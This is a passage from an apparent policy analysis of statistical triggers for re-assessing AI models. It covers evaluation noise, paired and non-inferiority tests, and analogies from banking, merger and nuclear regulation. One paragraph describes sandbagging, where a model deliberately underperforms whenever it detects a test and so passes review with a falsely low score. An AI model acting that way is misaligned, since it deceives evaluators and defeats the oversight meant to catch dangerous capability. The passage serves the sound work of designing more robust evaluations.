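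With the table's 1,230 tasks, a developer can catch a true rise of 5 points 80% of the time only by setting the trigger at a measured rise of about 3.3 points. If the trigger is set at 5 points, the measured rise will exceed it only about half the time, however many tasks there are. The margin in the rule should therefore be smaller than the rise the developer is worried about, and the test has to be precise enough that noise alone rarely produces a rise as large as the margin.

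### Running both models on the same tasks

The cheapest improvement is to give both models identical tasks and compare them task by task. Neither model then gains from an easier set of questions. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, add nothing to the difference, so the noise comes only from the tasks on which they disagree. If b is the share that only the new model solves and c the share that only the old model solves, the standard error of the difference is

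√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

If two models each solve 50 of 100 tasks and their successes are unrelated, they will disagree on about half the tasks, and the standard error of the difference between their scores will be 7.1 points. If they disagree on only 20 tasks, the standard error falls to 4.5 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many tests, the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score, which is half what independent samples would give. Where the rule holds, the developer needs about half as many tasks. The rise from 50% to 55% then requires roughly 615 tasks, which is practical, but the rise from 2% to 2.4% still requires roughly 8,300, which is impractical.

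Running each task several times and averaging the results also reduces noise, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 points with independent samples, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. But averaging can't remove the noise from the choice of tasks, and it would help less in METR's data, where repeated attempts at a task usually had the same outcome.

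Noise between runs is large enough to trigger a review when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. The rise from its worst run to its best, 5.4 points or 27%, would exceed both the 5-point and the 20% margins. Comparing the extremes of ten runs exaggerates the problem. The standard deviation for this agent was 1.8 points, so two runs chosen at random would typically differ by about 2.5 points.

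The agent produced this spread at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model give the same answer every time. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

To make a paired comparison, the developer needs the reference model's result on every task, not just its published total, and ideally the ability to run that model again.

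### When the usual formulas fail

The calculations so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages follow a bell curve when samples are large. Bowyer and colleagues show that such calculations are unreliable on small tests. If a model fails every task, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model could never succeed. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

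They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. For a model that solves none of 100 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. For a model that solves 2, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%, whereas the usual formula gives one that starts below zero. A measured baseline of 2% is therefore compatible with true rates that differ more than tenfold, and a relative margin multiplies that uncertain baseline.

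For a paired comparison on a small test, counting the tasks on which the two models' results differ is simpler and more reliable. Suppose the new model solves three tasks that the old one failed, and fails none that the old one solved. If the models were equally good, each difference would be like a coin toss, and all three would favor the new model one time in eight. Five out of five would happen one time in 32, the first such result with a probability below 5%. So on a test with 100 tasks and a baseline of 2%, the smallest rise that meets this 5% threshold is from 2% to 7%. For a severe hazard, a developer may still want a 20% relative margin, which a single extra success exceeds, but it shouldn't expect the alarms to be reliable.

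### Making weak data lead to review

A developer could build uncertainty into a trigger by requiring review only if a rise in score is statistically significant, but that gives developers an incentive to use small tests, which seldom show a significant rise.

Non-inferiority trials reverse the burden of proof. Before the trial, the investigators set a margin, which is the most benefit they would give up in return for a new treatment's other advantages, such as lower cost. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the new treatment and the old one, and accept the new one only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. If the trial is too small, the interval is too wide and the new treatment fails, even if it looked as good as the old one.

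Under an AI rule, the new model would avoid a full assessment only if the upper limit of the interval for its score rise were below the margin. The table applies this to a 5-point margin, assuming independent samples and an upper limit that the true rise should exceed only 5% of the time.

| Measured scores | Tasks per model | Upper limit of the rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 100 | 7.0 points | review |
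| 10% and 10% | 1,000 | 2.2 points | no review |
| 10% and 14% | 100 | 11.5 points | review |
| 10% and 14% | 1,000 | 6.4 points | review |
| 10% and 14% | 10,000 | 4.8 points | no review |

A simple 5-point margin would not have triggered review in any of these cases. A rule that required a statistically significant rise would not have triggered review for the model in the third row, because a 4-point rise on 100 tasks could be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the same scores would have triggered review under that rule.

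This seems much the better arrangement for a safety rule, because a developer that wants to avoid full assessments has to pay for a good test. The price is a lot of false alarms when tests are small. For two equal models at 50%, each needs about 1,240 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. At a baseline of 2%, the 5-point margin needs only about 100 tasks, while a 20% relative margin needs about 18,000. (The test also doesn't prevent small rises from adding up if each new model becomes the next one's reference.)

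Statistics can't determine the margin itself. According to Quartagno and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration suggests that for licensing trials the margin can come from earlier trials of the standard treatment against a placebo. The new treatment shouldn't fall short of the standard one by more than the benefit the standard one showed over the placebo. An AI developer could do something similar only if it had measured how much the reference model helps an attacker compared with having no model.

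### Trials in which the two margins disagreed

The choice between points and ratios changes verdicts. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial of antibiotics with 400 patients in each group. Treatment fails in 20 patients on the standard drug (5%) and 24 on the new one (6%). The investigators had expected a failure rate of 5% and would accept any rate below 10%.

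The margin can be expressed as a difference of 5 percentage points or as a doubling of the risk. The new drug passes the difference test because the 95% interval, −2.2 to +4.2 points, stays below 5. It fails the ratio test because the interval for the ratio, 0.67 to 2.14, extends above 2. The data are consistent with true failure rates of 3% and 7%, which are only 4 points apart but more than a doubling. A trial with the ratio margin therefore needs 832 patients per group to reach 90% power, compared with 400 for the difference margin.

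In real trials, absolute and relative margins usually disagree when outcomes are rarer than the investigators planned for. Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, examined 48 comparisons from heart trials that used absolute margins. When they converted each margin into the ratio it implied at the planned event rate and applied that ratio to the observed rate, the conclusion changed in 11 of the 48.

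One of them was SMART-CHOICE, a trial with 2,993 patients. The investigators expected bad outcomes in 4.0% of the control group and allowed an extra 1.8 points with the new treatment, which is a ratio of 1.45. Only 2.5% of the control group had bad outcomes, and at that rate the same ratio allows an extra 1.1 points. The upper limit for the new treatment was an extra 1.3 points, so it passed the original margin and failed the recalculated one.

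Ten of the 11 treatments passed at first and failed after the recalculation. None of the ten reports included a warning about this in its conclusions. The eleventh, OPTIMIZE IDE, failed at first but would have passed after the recalculation. Its control group had bad outcomes in 9.5% of cases instead of the planned 6.5%, which widened the margin from 3.6 to 5.2 points. The upper limit was 3.8, above the original margin but below the new one.

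Greco and colleagues conclude that trials should use a relative margin or report one alongside the absolute margin. But their recalculation assumes that the investigators cared about the ratio, not the absolute difference. If the most they could accept was 1.8 extra bad outcomes per 100 patients, the original conclusion about SMART-CHOICE was right. Nobody can tell which they meant unless it is explained in the protocol.

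An AI developer can avoid this by recording the baseline it assumed when it chose the margin and what should happen if the actual baseline differs. White and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a discrepancy would change the margin, who would decide, and how the new margin would work. Changing the margin after seeing the data raises the risk of a wrong verdict, so in their own design they use a stricter significance level (0.75% instead of 2.5%) whenever the margin changes.

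### Several benchmarks at once

If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will raise an alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10) even if the new model is no more capable than the old one. If the tests share graders or hardware, their errors will tend to move together, and the chance of at least one false alarm will probably be between 5% and 40%.

The EU code requires all relevant scores to be no higher than the reference model's. Without an allowance for error, an equally capable model has at best slightly more than an even chance of passing each test, because a tie counts as a pass. Ignoring ties, it would pass all ten of ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts. The rule therefore needs an allowance that grows with the number of tests. To keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%, each of the ten tests needs a rate of about 0.5%.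 With 100 tasks in each test and a baseline of 50%, that widens the margin from 11.6 points for a single test to about 18, which would hide a very large improvement.

Under the non-inferiority approach, the margin doesn't need to change when more tests are added. If a model must pass every test to avoid review, and its true rise exceeds the margin on even one of them, that test alone keeps the chance of wrongly clearing it at or below 5%. But each added test makes harmless models less likely to pass them all. If a model with no true rise has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% takes a little over twice as many tasks on each test.

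Averaging the ten scores would avoid the problem but create a worse one, because it could hide a jump in one dangerous skill, which the trigger should catch. A 20-point rise on one benchmark moves the average by only 2 points. A developer would do better to run a few precise tests for each risk than many small ones.

### Noise that the formulas leave out

Sampling formulas assume that only the tasks and the model's answers vary, but the set-up also varies and can matter more than the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports the effect of changing only the computing resources available to an agent. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, corrected faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, after finding defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) examines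 tests in which one AI model grades another's answers. The table shows results from these three papers alongside two from Bjarnason and colleagues for the coding model DeepSWE-preview.

| What changed | Effect on the result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources, from strict limits to none, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Five times the memory on SWE-bench | 1.5 points | Anthropic |
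| Correction of faulty tasks | up to 12 points | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Temperature of 1.0 instead of 0 | 11 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Five attempts per task instead of one | 18.5 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| More detailed instructions for the AI grader | 28.9 points in leniency | *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* |
| A different AI grader | up to 56.1 points in leniency | *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* |

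Most of these effects are larger than a 5-point margin. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points on agentic tests unless the testers have documented and matched the set-ups. That threshold looks small compared with the effects in some of the other rows.

Adding questions to an evaluation doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of grader, so the confidence intervals become narrower without becoming more accurate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 answers to safety prompts and found that the choice among three AI graders accounted for 44% of the error variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In the paper's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so the correct ones were two to three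 times as large. Using three graders and three prompts cut the standard error roughly in half, at nine times the cost.

A strict grader distorts a comparison between two models less than it distorts a single score, because most of the strictness cancels out if the same grader marks both. It doesn't cancel out if the grader favours one model's style, or if a different grader produced the baseline score last year. Correcting faulty tasks also affects comparisons less than single scores, provided both models take the same version. Buchanan and colleagues found that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed after the repairs, but comparing an old score on the faulty version with a new one on the corrected version could show a false rise of 12 points. Rerunning the reference model whenever the test changes avoids this error.

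Matching the set-up is harder for token budgets, which limit how much text an agent can read and write during a task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models solved around 8% of its narrow cyberattack tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more. AISI reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so there is no obvious level at which to stop raising it.

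Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Testing a newer and an older model at the same small budget can therefore hide much of the difference between them. A developer should compare the models at several budgets, including the largest that a serious attacker could afford.

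Better elicitation can also raise a score, and that gain is real even though it doesn't come from the new model. Suppose the reference model scored 10% when the developer assessed it. With today's tools, it scores 13% and the new model scores 14%. The new model accounts for only 1 of the 4 points. But attackers have today's tools too, so the original assessment, which found a score of 10% acceptable, is out of date even for the reference model. Counting only the 1-point difference would clear the new model based on that assessment. The trigger should use the 4-point rise, or the developer should first reassess the reference model at 13%.

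A developer can measure part of the noise in its evaluation by testing the reference model against itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, alongside paired comparisons and equivalence tests. If a developer repeats its whole procedure on an unchanged model, on different days and with its usual hardware, any alarm is false. If a fifth of these trials raise an alarm, the margin is too narrow for the test.

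The null test can't detect an error that is the same in every run. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can cause such an error, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for it. A new model that sandbags whenever it detects a test could score 10% every time while being capable of 30%. More tasks and runs would then narrow the interval around the wrong number and make the model more likely to pass a non-inferiority test.

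## How can absolute and relative margins be combined?

A rule can require review when a rise in score exceeds either margin, or only when it exceeds both. It can also vary the margin with the baseline, or combine a margin on the rise with a threshold on the score itself. With an absolute margin of 5 percentage points and a relative margin of 20%, requiring both is the weakest choice for safety, because a rise must then exceed the larger margin. Requiring either is much safer, although it still fails when the baseline score is close to 100%.

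Bank accountants, nuclear regulators and competition authorities have used combined rules for years and have run into some of the problems an AI rule would face.

### Four designs on the same scores

One condition describes each design. As before, p0 is the baseline score, p1 the new score, a is 5 points and r is 20%.

- Either margin: review if p1 is above the smaller of p0 + a and p0 × (1 + r).
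- Both margins: review if p1 is above the larger of those two numbers.
- Sliding margin: review if p1 is above p0 + m, where m depends on the baseline. Here m is 0.1 × √[p0(1 − p0)], which gives 5 points at a baseline of 50%, 3 points at 10% or 90%, and 1 point at 1%.
- Change margin with a level threshold: review if the score has risen by more than a and is now above a fixed level, here 50%. A looser "or" version requires only one of the two.

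The table applies them to the four pairs of scores from the discussion of low and high baselines.

| Scores | Either margin | Both margins | Sliding margin | Up over 5 points and above 50% | Up over 5 points or above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | fires | does not fire | fires | does not fire | does not fire |
| 40% to 46% | fires | does not fire | fires | does not fire | fires |
| 90% to 96% | fires | does not fire | fires | fires | fires |
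| 96% to 99% | does not fire | does not fire | fires | does not fire | fires |

The either-margin rule acts as a relative margin below a baseline of 25% and as an absolute margin above it, so the stricter margin always applies. No score can rise by more than 5 points without a review. The rule produces more false alarms, but only about as many as the stricter margin would produce alone, because both margins are applied to the same two scores.

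The both-margins rule, by contrast, fires for none of the four pairs. It is as lenient as the absolute margin at low baselines and as the relative margin at high ones, so it can't fire when the baseline is about 83% or higher. Someone would presumably choose it because it produces few false alarms.

This criticism depends on the size of the absolute margin, though. A margin of 1 point instead of 5 filters out only tiny changes. A rise from 2 solved tasks to 3 out of 100 is a 50% increase but only 1 point, so it no longer triggers review, while the rise from 1% to 3% still does. Above a baseline of 5%, the 1-point margin has no effect because a 20% rise is already more than 1 point.

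A developer could then require review if the score rises by more than 5 points, or by more than 1 point and more than 20% of the baseline. This rule triggers review for the first three pairs. If the baseline is zero on 100 tasks, it triggers review at the second success instead of the first.

The sliding margin is harder to check, but its false-alarm rate varies less with the baseline score because the margin is proportional to that score's standard error. With about 540 independent tasks per model, two equally capable models would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time at a baseline of 50%, and somewhat more often at 2%. At a 2% baseline on the same test, the 20% margin would trigger a false alarm about a third of the time.

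But because the sliding margin follows noise, it triggers review when a score rises from 96% to 99%, whether or not the rise makes the model more dangerous. It also shrinks to zero when the baseline is zero, so that any success triggers review. It therefore needs a minimum size.

If a rule adds a level threshold, so that review requires both a rise and a score above 50%, a model can go from 0% to 50% without a full assessment. That is defensible only if the developer has good reason to think models scoring below 50% aren't dangerous. If instead either a rise or a score above 50% triggers review, every successor that scores above 50% needs a full assessment, even if its score hasn't changed, so the margin no longer saves any work above that level.

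### Bank loans: a multiple, a floor and a missed payment

IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, contains a change trigger that banks apply to their loans. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) added these rules in July 2014, and they took effect in January 2018, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 9 Financial Instruments* (2026). A bank normally recognises the losses it expects from defaults over the next 12 months. If a loan's credit risk has increased significantly since the bank made the loan, the bank must instead recognise the losses it expects over the loan's whole life.

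The standard, in a paragraph reproduced in the IFRS Foundation's *Significant increases in credit risk* (2015), treats a given absolute change in the risk of default as more significant for a loan with a lower initial risk. For example, a rise in the probability of default from 0.5% to 1.5% triples the risk, while the same absolute rise from 10% to 11% increases it by only a tenth.

A bank that lends to a risky borrower can charge enough interest to cover the expected losses. The IASB rejected a fixed level of risk as the trigger partly because such loans would always be above it, even though the bank had priced them correctly. If the level were set too high, too many loans would stay below it and banks would understate their losses. The previous standard, IAS 39, had a version of this problem because it waited for objective evidence that a loan was impaired.

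A purely relative test would pick up changes that don't matter, such as a rise in a loan's risk from 0.02% to 0.06%. IFRS 9 therefore lets a bank assume there has been no significant increase if the loan's risk is still low at the reporting date. An investment-grade credit rating is the standard's example of low risk. This absolute floor applies to the current level of risk, not to the size of the rise.

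The third part is a backstop. However a bank measures the change, the standard presumes a significant increase in credit risk once a payment is more than 30 days overdue, though the bank can rebut this with evidence. The bank can't wait for missed payments if it can get better forward-looking information at reasonable cost, because credit risk usually rises before the borrower misses a payment.

IFRS 9 doesn't set a multiple, but European supervisors used one in the 2018 stress test of EU banks. The Open Risk Manual's *Significant Increase in Credit Risk* describes the rule from the draft method: as a backstop, banks had to assume a significant increase in credit risk when a loan's annual probability of default tripled. It calls this "a 200% relative increase", which helps because some readers would take a threefold increase to mean 300%.

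The table shows how the parts work together for an invented bank that uses the tripling rule and treats an annual default probability below 0.3% as low.

| Default probability | Relative to the start | Absolute change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% to 0.2% | 4 times | +0.15 points | 12-month losses, because the risk is still low |
| 0.5% to 2% | 4 times | +1.5 points | lifetime losses |
| 10% to 20% | 2 times | +10 points | 12-month losses, unless a payment is over 30 days late or other evidence shows a significant increase |

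The last loan adds the most expected defaults, but the multiple misses it. A bank can't ignore the loan on that basis, because the standard requires banks to consider all reasonable and supportable information. A developer that copied only the multiple, however, would have the usual problem with relative margins, which is that they miss large absolute increases from high baselines.

### What regulators found when banks required both

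The IASB's *Feedback analysis* (2024), a staff paper that reviews how these rules work in practice, gives fairly good evidence against requiring both margins. Banking and securities regulators reported that some banks delayed recognizing lifetime losses until a loan had met both an absolute and a relative threshold. They also reported that some banks set arbitrarily high thresholds, and that some relaxed their thresholds for groups of loans whose quality was likely to get worse.

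An AI developer would also be tempted to widen a margin just before a much better model arrives, because that is easier than arguing about the model afterwards.

Almost all respondents to the review still supported the general approach and said it had worked as intended, including during the covid-19 pandemic. Many banks and other companies liked being able to use their own risk management methods, but many regulators and accounting firms said that differences in those methods didn't always explain why similar loans were treated differently.

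IASB staff recommended no change. They argued that any single measure would be arbitrary and couldn't suit every product and region, so the gain in comparability would be questionable. They also noted that banks had already built their systems around the existing rules. These arguments are reasonable for an accounting standard, where investors can read a bank's disclosures about its method, but weaker for AI rules that keep the developer's reasoning confidential.

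Botha, Oberholzer and colleagues (2023) agree in *Defining and comparing SICR-events for classifying impaired loans under IFRS 9* that the common approach of comparing the change in default probability with a threshold depends on an arbitrary choice.

The low-risk floor has also caused disagreement. According to the IASB paper, the European Banking Authority reported in November 2023 that banks used the exemption more broadly than expected, while a few respondents complained that regulators and auditors discouraged its use. Floors seem to lead to such disputes because everything below them is exempt from the main test.

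The standard allows a shortcut, and AI developers may want something similar. For a group of loans with similar initial risk, a bank may take the highest initial risk it accepts and treat anything above that as a significant increase. The IFRS Foundation paper discusses a bank that grades loans from 1 (safest) to 10 and offers one product, on identical terms, to borrowers in grades 1 to 5. The bank wanted to know whether it could use one cut-off grade for all of them.

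Suppose the risk doubles with each grade and the cut-off is grade 5. A loan that starts in grade 1 can become 16 times as risky without crossing the cut-off. A developer that used one score threshold for its small and large models would have the same problem, because the small models could improve many times over before anyone reviewed them.

### Mergers: a level and a change together

US competition authorities use an "and" rule. They measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in percent. Five firms with 20% each give an index of 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two firms with shares of x and y merge, the index rises by

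(x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy

so a merger of two of these firms adds 800 points.

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, presumes that a merger substantially lessens competition if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points, which is an absolute margin, and meets one of two other conditions. Either the index is above 1,800 after the merger, or the merged firm has more than 30% of the market.

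Neither condition would be enough alone. In a market with 12 equal firms, a merger between two of them raises the index by about 139 points, but only to 972, and 11 competitors remain. A rule based only on the change would flag this merger. In the market with five large firms, suppose one of the five had 18% and two small rivals had 1% each. If the two small firms merged, they would add 2 points to an index already above 1,800. A rule based only on the level would flag that merger, although it would hardly change the market.

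The combination still lets through some mergers that look doubtful. A firm with 45% of a market can buy a rival with 1% without meeting either presumption, because the change is only 90 points.

For AI scores, the equivalent would be a small change margin that applies only above a certain level. With a level of 50% and a margin of 1 point, the rule would trigger review for the rises from 90% to 96% and from 96% to 99%, so it would be sensitive where a model is close to a dangerous level. It would ignore the other two pairs. Competition authorities can ignore changes below their threshold because small firms in a crowded market have little power to raise prices. But a model that solves 3% of hazardous tasks may already be useful to an attacker who can retry, so a safety rule needs another test for low scores.

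The form of this rule has lasted longer than its numbers. The thresholds of 1,800 and 100 applied from 1982 to 2010, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. The 2010 guidelines raised them to 2,500 and 200, and the 2023 guidelines restored the earlier ones. The 2010 version also had a middle band for mergers that "often warrant scrutiny", such as those that raised the index by more than 100 in a market with an index between 1,500 and 2,500. The same merger, taking the index from 1,900 to 2,050, would therefore have fallen in the middle band in 2011 and met the presumption of harm in 2024.

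Critics object to the role of concentration itself. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* associates the change with older theories of harm and past enforcement that was aggressive and inconsistent. It also claims that the 2010 guidelines didn't take a structural approach, which is an overstatement because they included a presumption based on a concentration level of 2,500 and an increase of 200. The Congressional Research Service (2024) had a different doubt, saying it remained to be seen whether courts would give market structure independent weight.

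The thresholds have survived a change of government. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) reports that Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed to chair the Federal Trade Commission, kept the guidelines because he valued stability and thought that rewriting them would be slow and expensive. These are reasons to avoid changing a threshold, but they are little evidence that 1,800 is the right one.

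### Nuclear plants: how much more risk a plant may add

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares a change with the total in a more graduated way. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), covers requests from plant operators to change a reactor's design or operation, for example by testing equipment less often. The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that would damage the core.

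| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | considers it without requiring the plant's total |
| from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| above 1 in 100,000 | does not normally consider it |

Even in the first row, the operator should concentrate on reducing the total if there are signs that it is well above 1 in 10,000. A second set of limits, each ten times stricter, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected.

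The guide grew out of a 1995 policy that encouraged wider use of risk estimates, partly to remove requirements that were stricter than necessary. Removing requirements can add risk, so the NRC needed to limit the increase. According to the guide, the NRC could in theory have allowed any increase that still left the public adequately protected. It chose to allow only small increases because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging.

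A similar rule for AI scores might ignore rises below 1 point, require review for rises above 5 points, and require review for anything in between unless the new score is below 20%. It would trigger review for every pair in the earlier table except the rise from 1% to 3%. This is better than a plain 5-point margin, which would also miss the rise from 96% to 99%.

The NRC describes the boundaries as approximate. Its review becomes more intensive as a request gets closer to one, and risk estimates are only one of five principles in the decision. An exception that matters for AI is that operators who approve changes themselves may not treat the guidelines as met if the numbers exceed them, and must go to the NRC instead.

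Whether the boundary should be blurred or firm seems to depend on who applies the trigger. A blurred boundary works if a regulator makes the decision and can ask for more analysis. AI developers mostly apply triggers to their own models, so they need a firm number, with the regulator free to make exceptions.

A speaker at a 2010 NRC meeting who had worked with the guide's thresholds called them very effective after more than ten years of use. This was the speaker's opinion, not the result of an independent test.

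### When the baseline risk fell

The best evidence about the thresholds comes from newer reactors. Fong and Dube explain that the estimated risks of new designs are typically at least ten times lower than those of existing plants, which raised doubts about fixed numerical limits.

The problem arose in the oversight process that the NRC uses to decide how much attention a fault at an operating plant deserves. This process is a closer parallel to a score-change trigger than the licensing rule. A fault gets extra attention if it raises the core damage frequency by more than 1 in 1,000,000 per year. At a plant with a baseline of 1 in 100,000,000, the risk would have to grow about a hundredfold to exceed that threshold.

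NRC staff tried the rule on hypothetical faults at new reactors. Several faults that staff thought deserved more attention didn't reach the threshold, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper, "Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors"* (2012), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers. An absolute margin can miss important increases in this way when the baseline is low.

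The staff proposed to keep the absolute threshold and add qualitative criteria as backstops. The committee preferred a sliding margin. A purely relative one would have been unfair to safer plants, because the Commission wanted them to have more operational flexibility, not less. In the committee's illustration:

- at a baseline of 1 in 10,000, a 1% increase gets extra attention, which equals the existing absolute threshold of 1 in 1,000,000
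- at a baseline of 1 in 100,000,000, the risk has to rise by a factor of about 10, an absolute increase of roughly 1 in 10,000,000

The baseline falls by a factor of 10,000 between these examples, while the permitted absolute increase falls by a factor of only 10. If the line between them is straight on logarithmic scales, the permitted increase is proportional to the fourth root of the baseline.

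This suggests a general way to write combined margins. Let the permitted rise be

m = c × p0^β

where c sets the overall size. If β is 0, the margin is absolute. If β is 1, it is relative. The committee's example corresponds to a β of about 0.25, and the sliding margin in the earlier table to about 0.5 at low scores.

The choice of β strongly affects the margin at low baselines. Suppose c gives a margin of 5 points at a baseline of 25%. At a baseline of 1%, the permitted rise is 2.2 points if β is 0.25, 1 point if β is 0.5, and 0.2 points if β is 1. A rise from 1% to 3% therefore triggers review if β is 0.5 or 1, but not if it is 0.25, the committee's exponent. Near the top of the scale, the formula needs the extra factor of 1 − p0 because test scores have a maximum, while core damage frequencies have no practical one.

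NRC staff rejected the proposal, citing their reading of Commission policy. The committee replied in *SECY-12-0081, "Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors"* (2012) that a sliding scale would only be a consistent way to measure whether a change in the safety margin was significant, and didn't amount to stricter safety limits for new plants. According to an NRC staff paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, recommended no change to the existing measures.

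In October 2012 the Commission asked the staff to reconsider relative measures. The staff responded in the NRC's *Recommendations for Risk-Informing the Reactor Oversight Process for New Reactors*, again favouring qualitative measures to supplement the numbers. At least one commissioner voted against this.

The committee had the better argument on consistency, because two inspectors applying a qualitative backstop may disagree about the same fault. But the staff's approach can catch a fault that the risk model doesn't represent, which a formula can't. Benchmarks can also leave out a lot, which is a reason for an AI rule to combine a formula with qualitative backstops.

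### AILuminate: ratios with a fixed top grade

AILuminate, an AI benchmark of hazardous prompts, combines ratios with a fixed level, though it grades safety and doesn't trigger review. MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks, uses it to give models one of five grades according to how often their answers violate MLCommons's standard.

| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference |
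| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | below 0.1%, whatever the reference |

According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the results of the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that did best on the test, rather than using an earlier model from the same developer. "Good" therefore means competitive with what is currently achievable.

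Suppose the reference gives violating answers to 10% of prompts. A model at 12% is rated Good and a model at 31% is rated Poor. If a better reference later lowers that figure to 5%, the model at 12% drops to Fair even though it hasn't changed. The threshold for Excellent stays fixed, which gives developers a stable target and prevents a model from earning the top grade only because the others are bad. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) lists the relative grading among the benchmark's limitations, since most grades don't measure safety in absolute terms.

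The grades would make a poor trigger for review. With a reference of 10%, a model's violation rate could more than double, from 6% to 14%, and its grade would still be Good. A rise from 14.9% to 15.1% would change the grade, even though it could easily be noise. Any rule with bands has this problem at the edges, which is a reason to prefer a margin measured from the model's own baseline.

### Why AI developers can't copy the numbers

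A bank can calculate its expected loss in money by multiplying the probability of default by the amount it would lose. It also makes enough loans to check its estimates. Core damage frequency is harder to check because such accidents are rare, and the NRC warns that the results depend on modelling assumptions. Still, the NRC uses it as a stand-in for an individual's risk of dying from cancer, and derives its limits from the goal that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the comparable risks people already face.

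A benchmark score has no such link to harm. A model that solves 4% of simplified hacking tasks doesn't have a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and doubling its score may multiply the harm by ten or leave it unchanged. An absolute floor is especially hard to transfer from one test to another. One chance in a million means the same thing at an old reactor and a new one, at least in principle, but 1 percentage point may mean something very different on an easy benchmark than on a hard one, so each test needs its own floor.

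The merger index is a closer match. It measures market structure rather than harm to customers, and the authorities use it to raise a presumption that further evidence can support or weaken. Crossing a score-change trigger should likewise establish no more than a presumption.

The pricing argument from banking partly carries over. A bank has already allowed for a loan's initial risk, so the threat comes from changes it didn't allow for. Similarly, a developer that has fully assessed its reference model has chosen safeguards to suit that model's abilities, but those safeguards don't account for a rise above that level. This argument holds only if the safeguards were adequate for the reference model.

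The arrears backstop works poorly for AI models. A payment that is 30 days late is an early warning, and the bank may still recover most of its money. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a serious misuse incident, and by the time one happens the harm may already be done. A time limit or a further round of testing is a better backstop for AI, because neither depends on an incident happening first.

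## Which earlier model should the new score be compared with?

The best simple choice is usually the last model that had a full assessment. If a developer compares each model with the release before it, small rises can add up without triggering a review. With a 5-point margin, five rises of 4 points take a score from 30% to 50%. With a 20% margin, five rises of 15% roughly double the score (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01).

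If a developer's score rose from 30% to 50% in one release, the rise would exceed both margins. The same rise spread over several releases could stay within them each time, so comparing with the last release favours developers that release often, whether or not they are trying to avoid review.

### How far a score can drift

If each release raises the score by as much as the margin allows, a score that starts at p0 reaches p0 + n × a after n releases under an absolute margin a, and p0 × (1 + r)^n under a relative margin r. The table shows the result after five releases.

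| Starting score | 5-point margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 35% | 25% |
| 30% | 55% | 75% |
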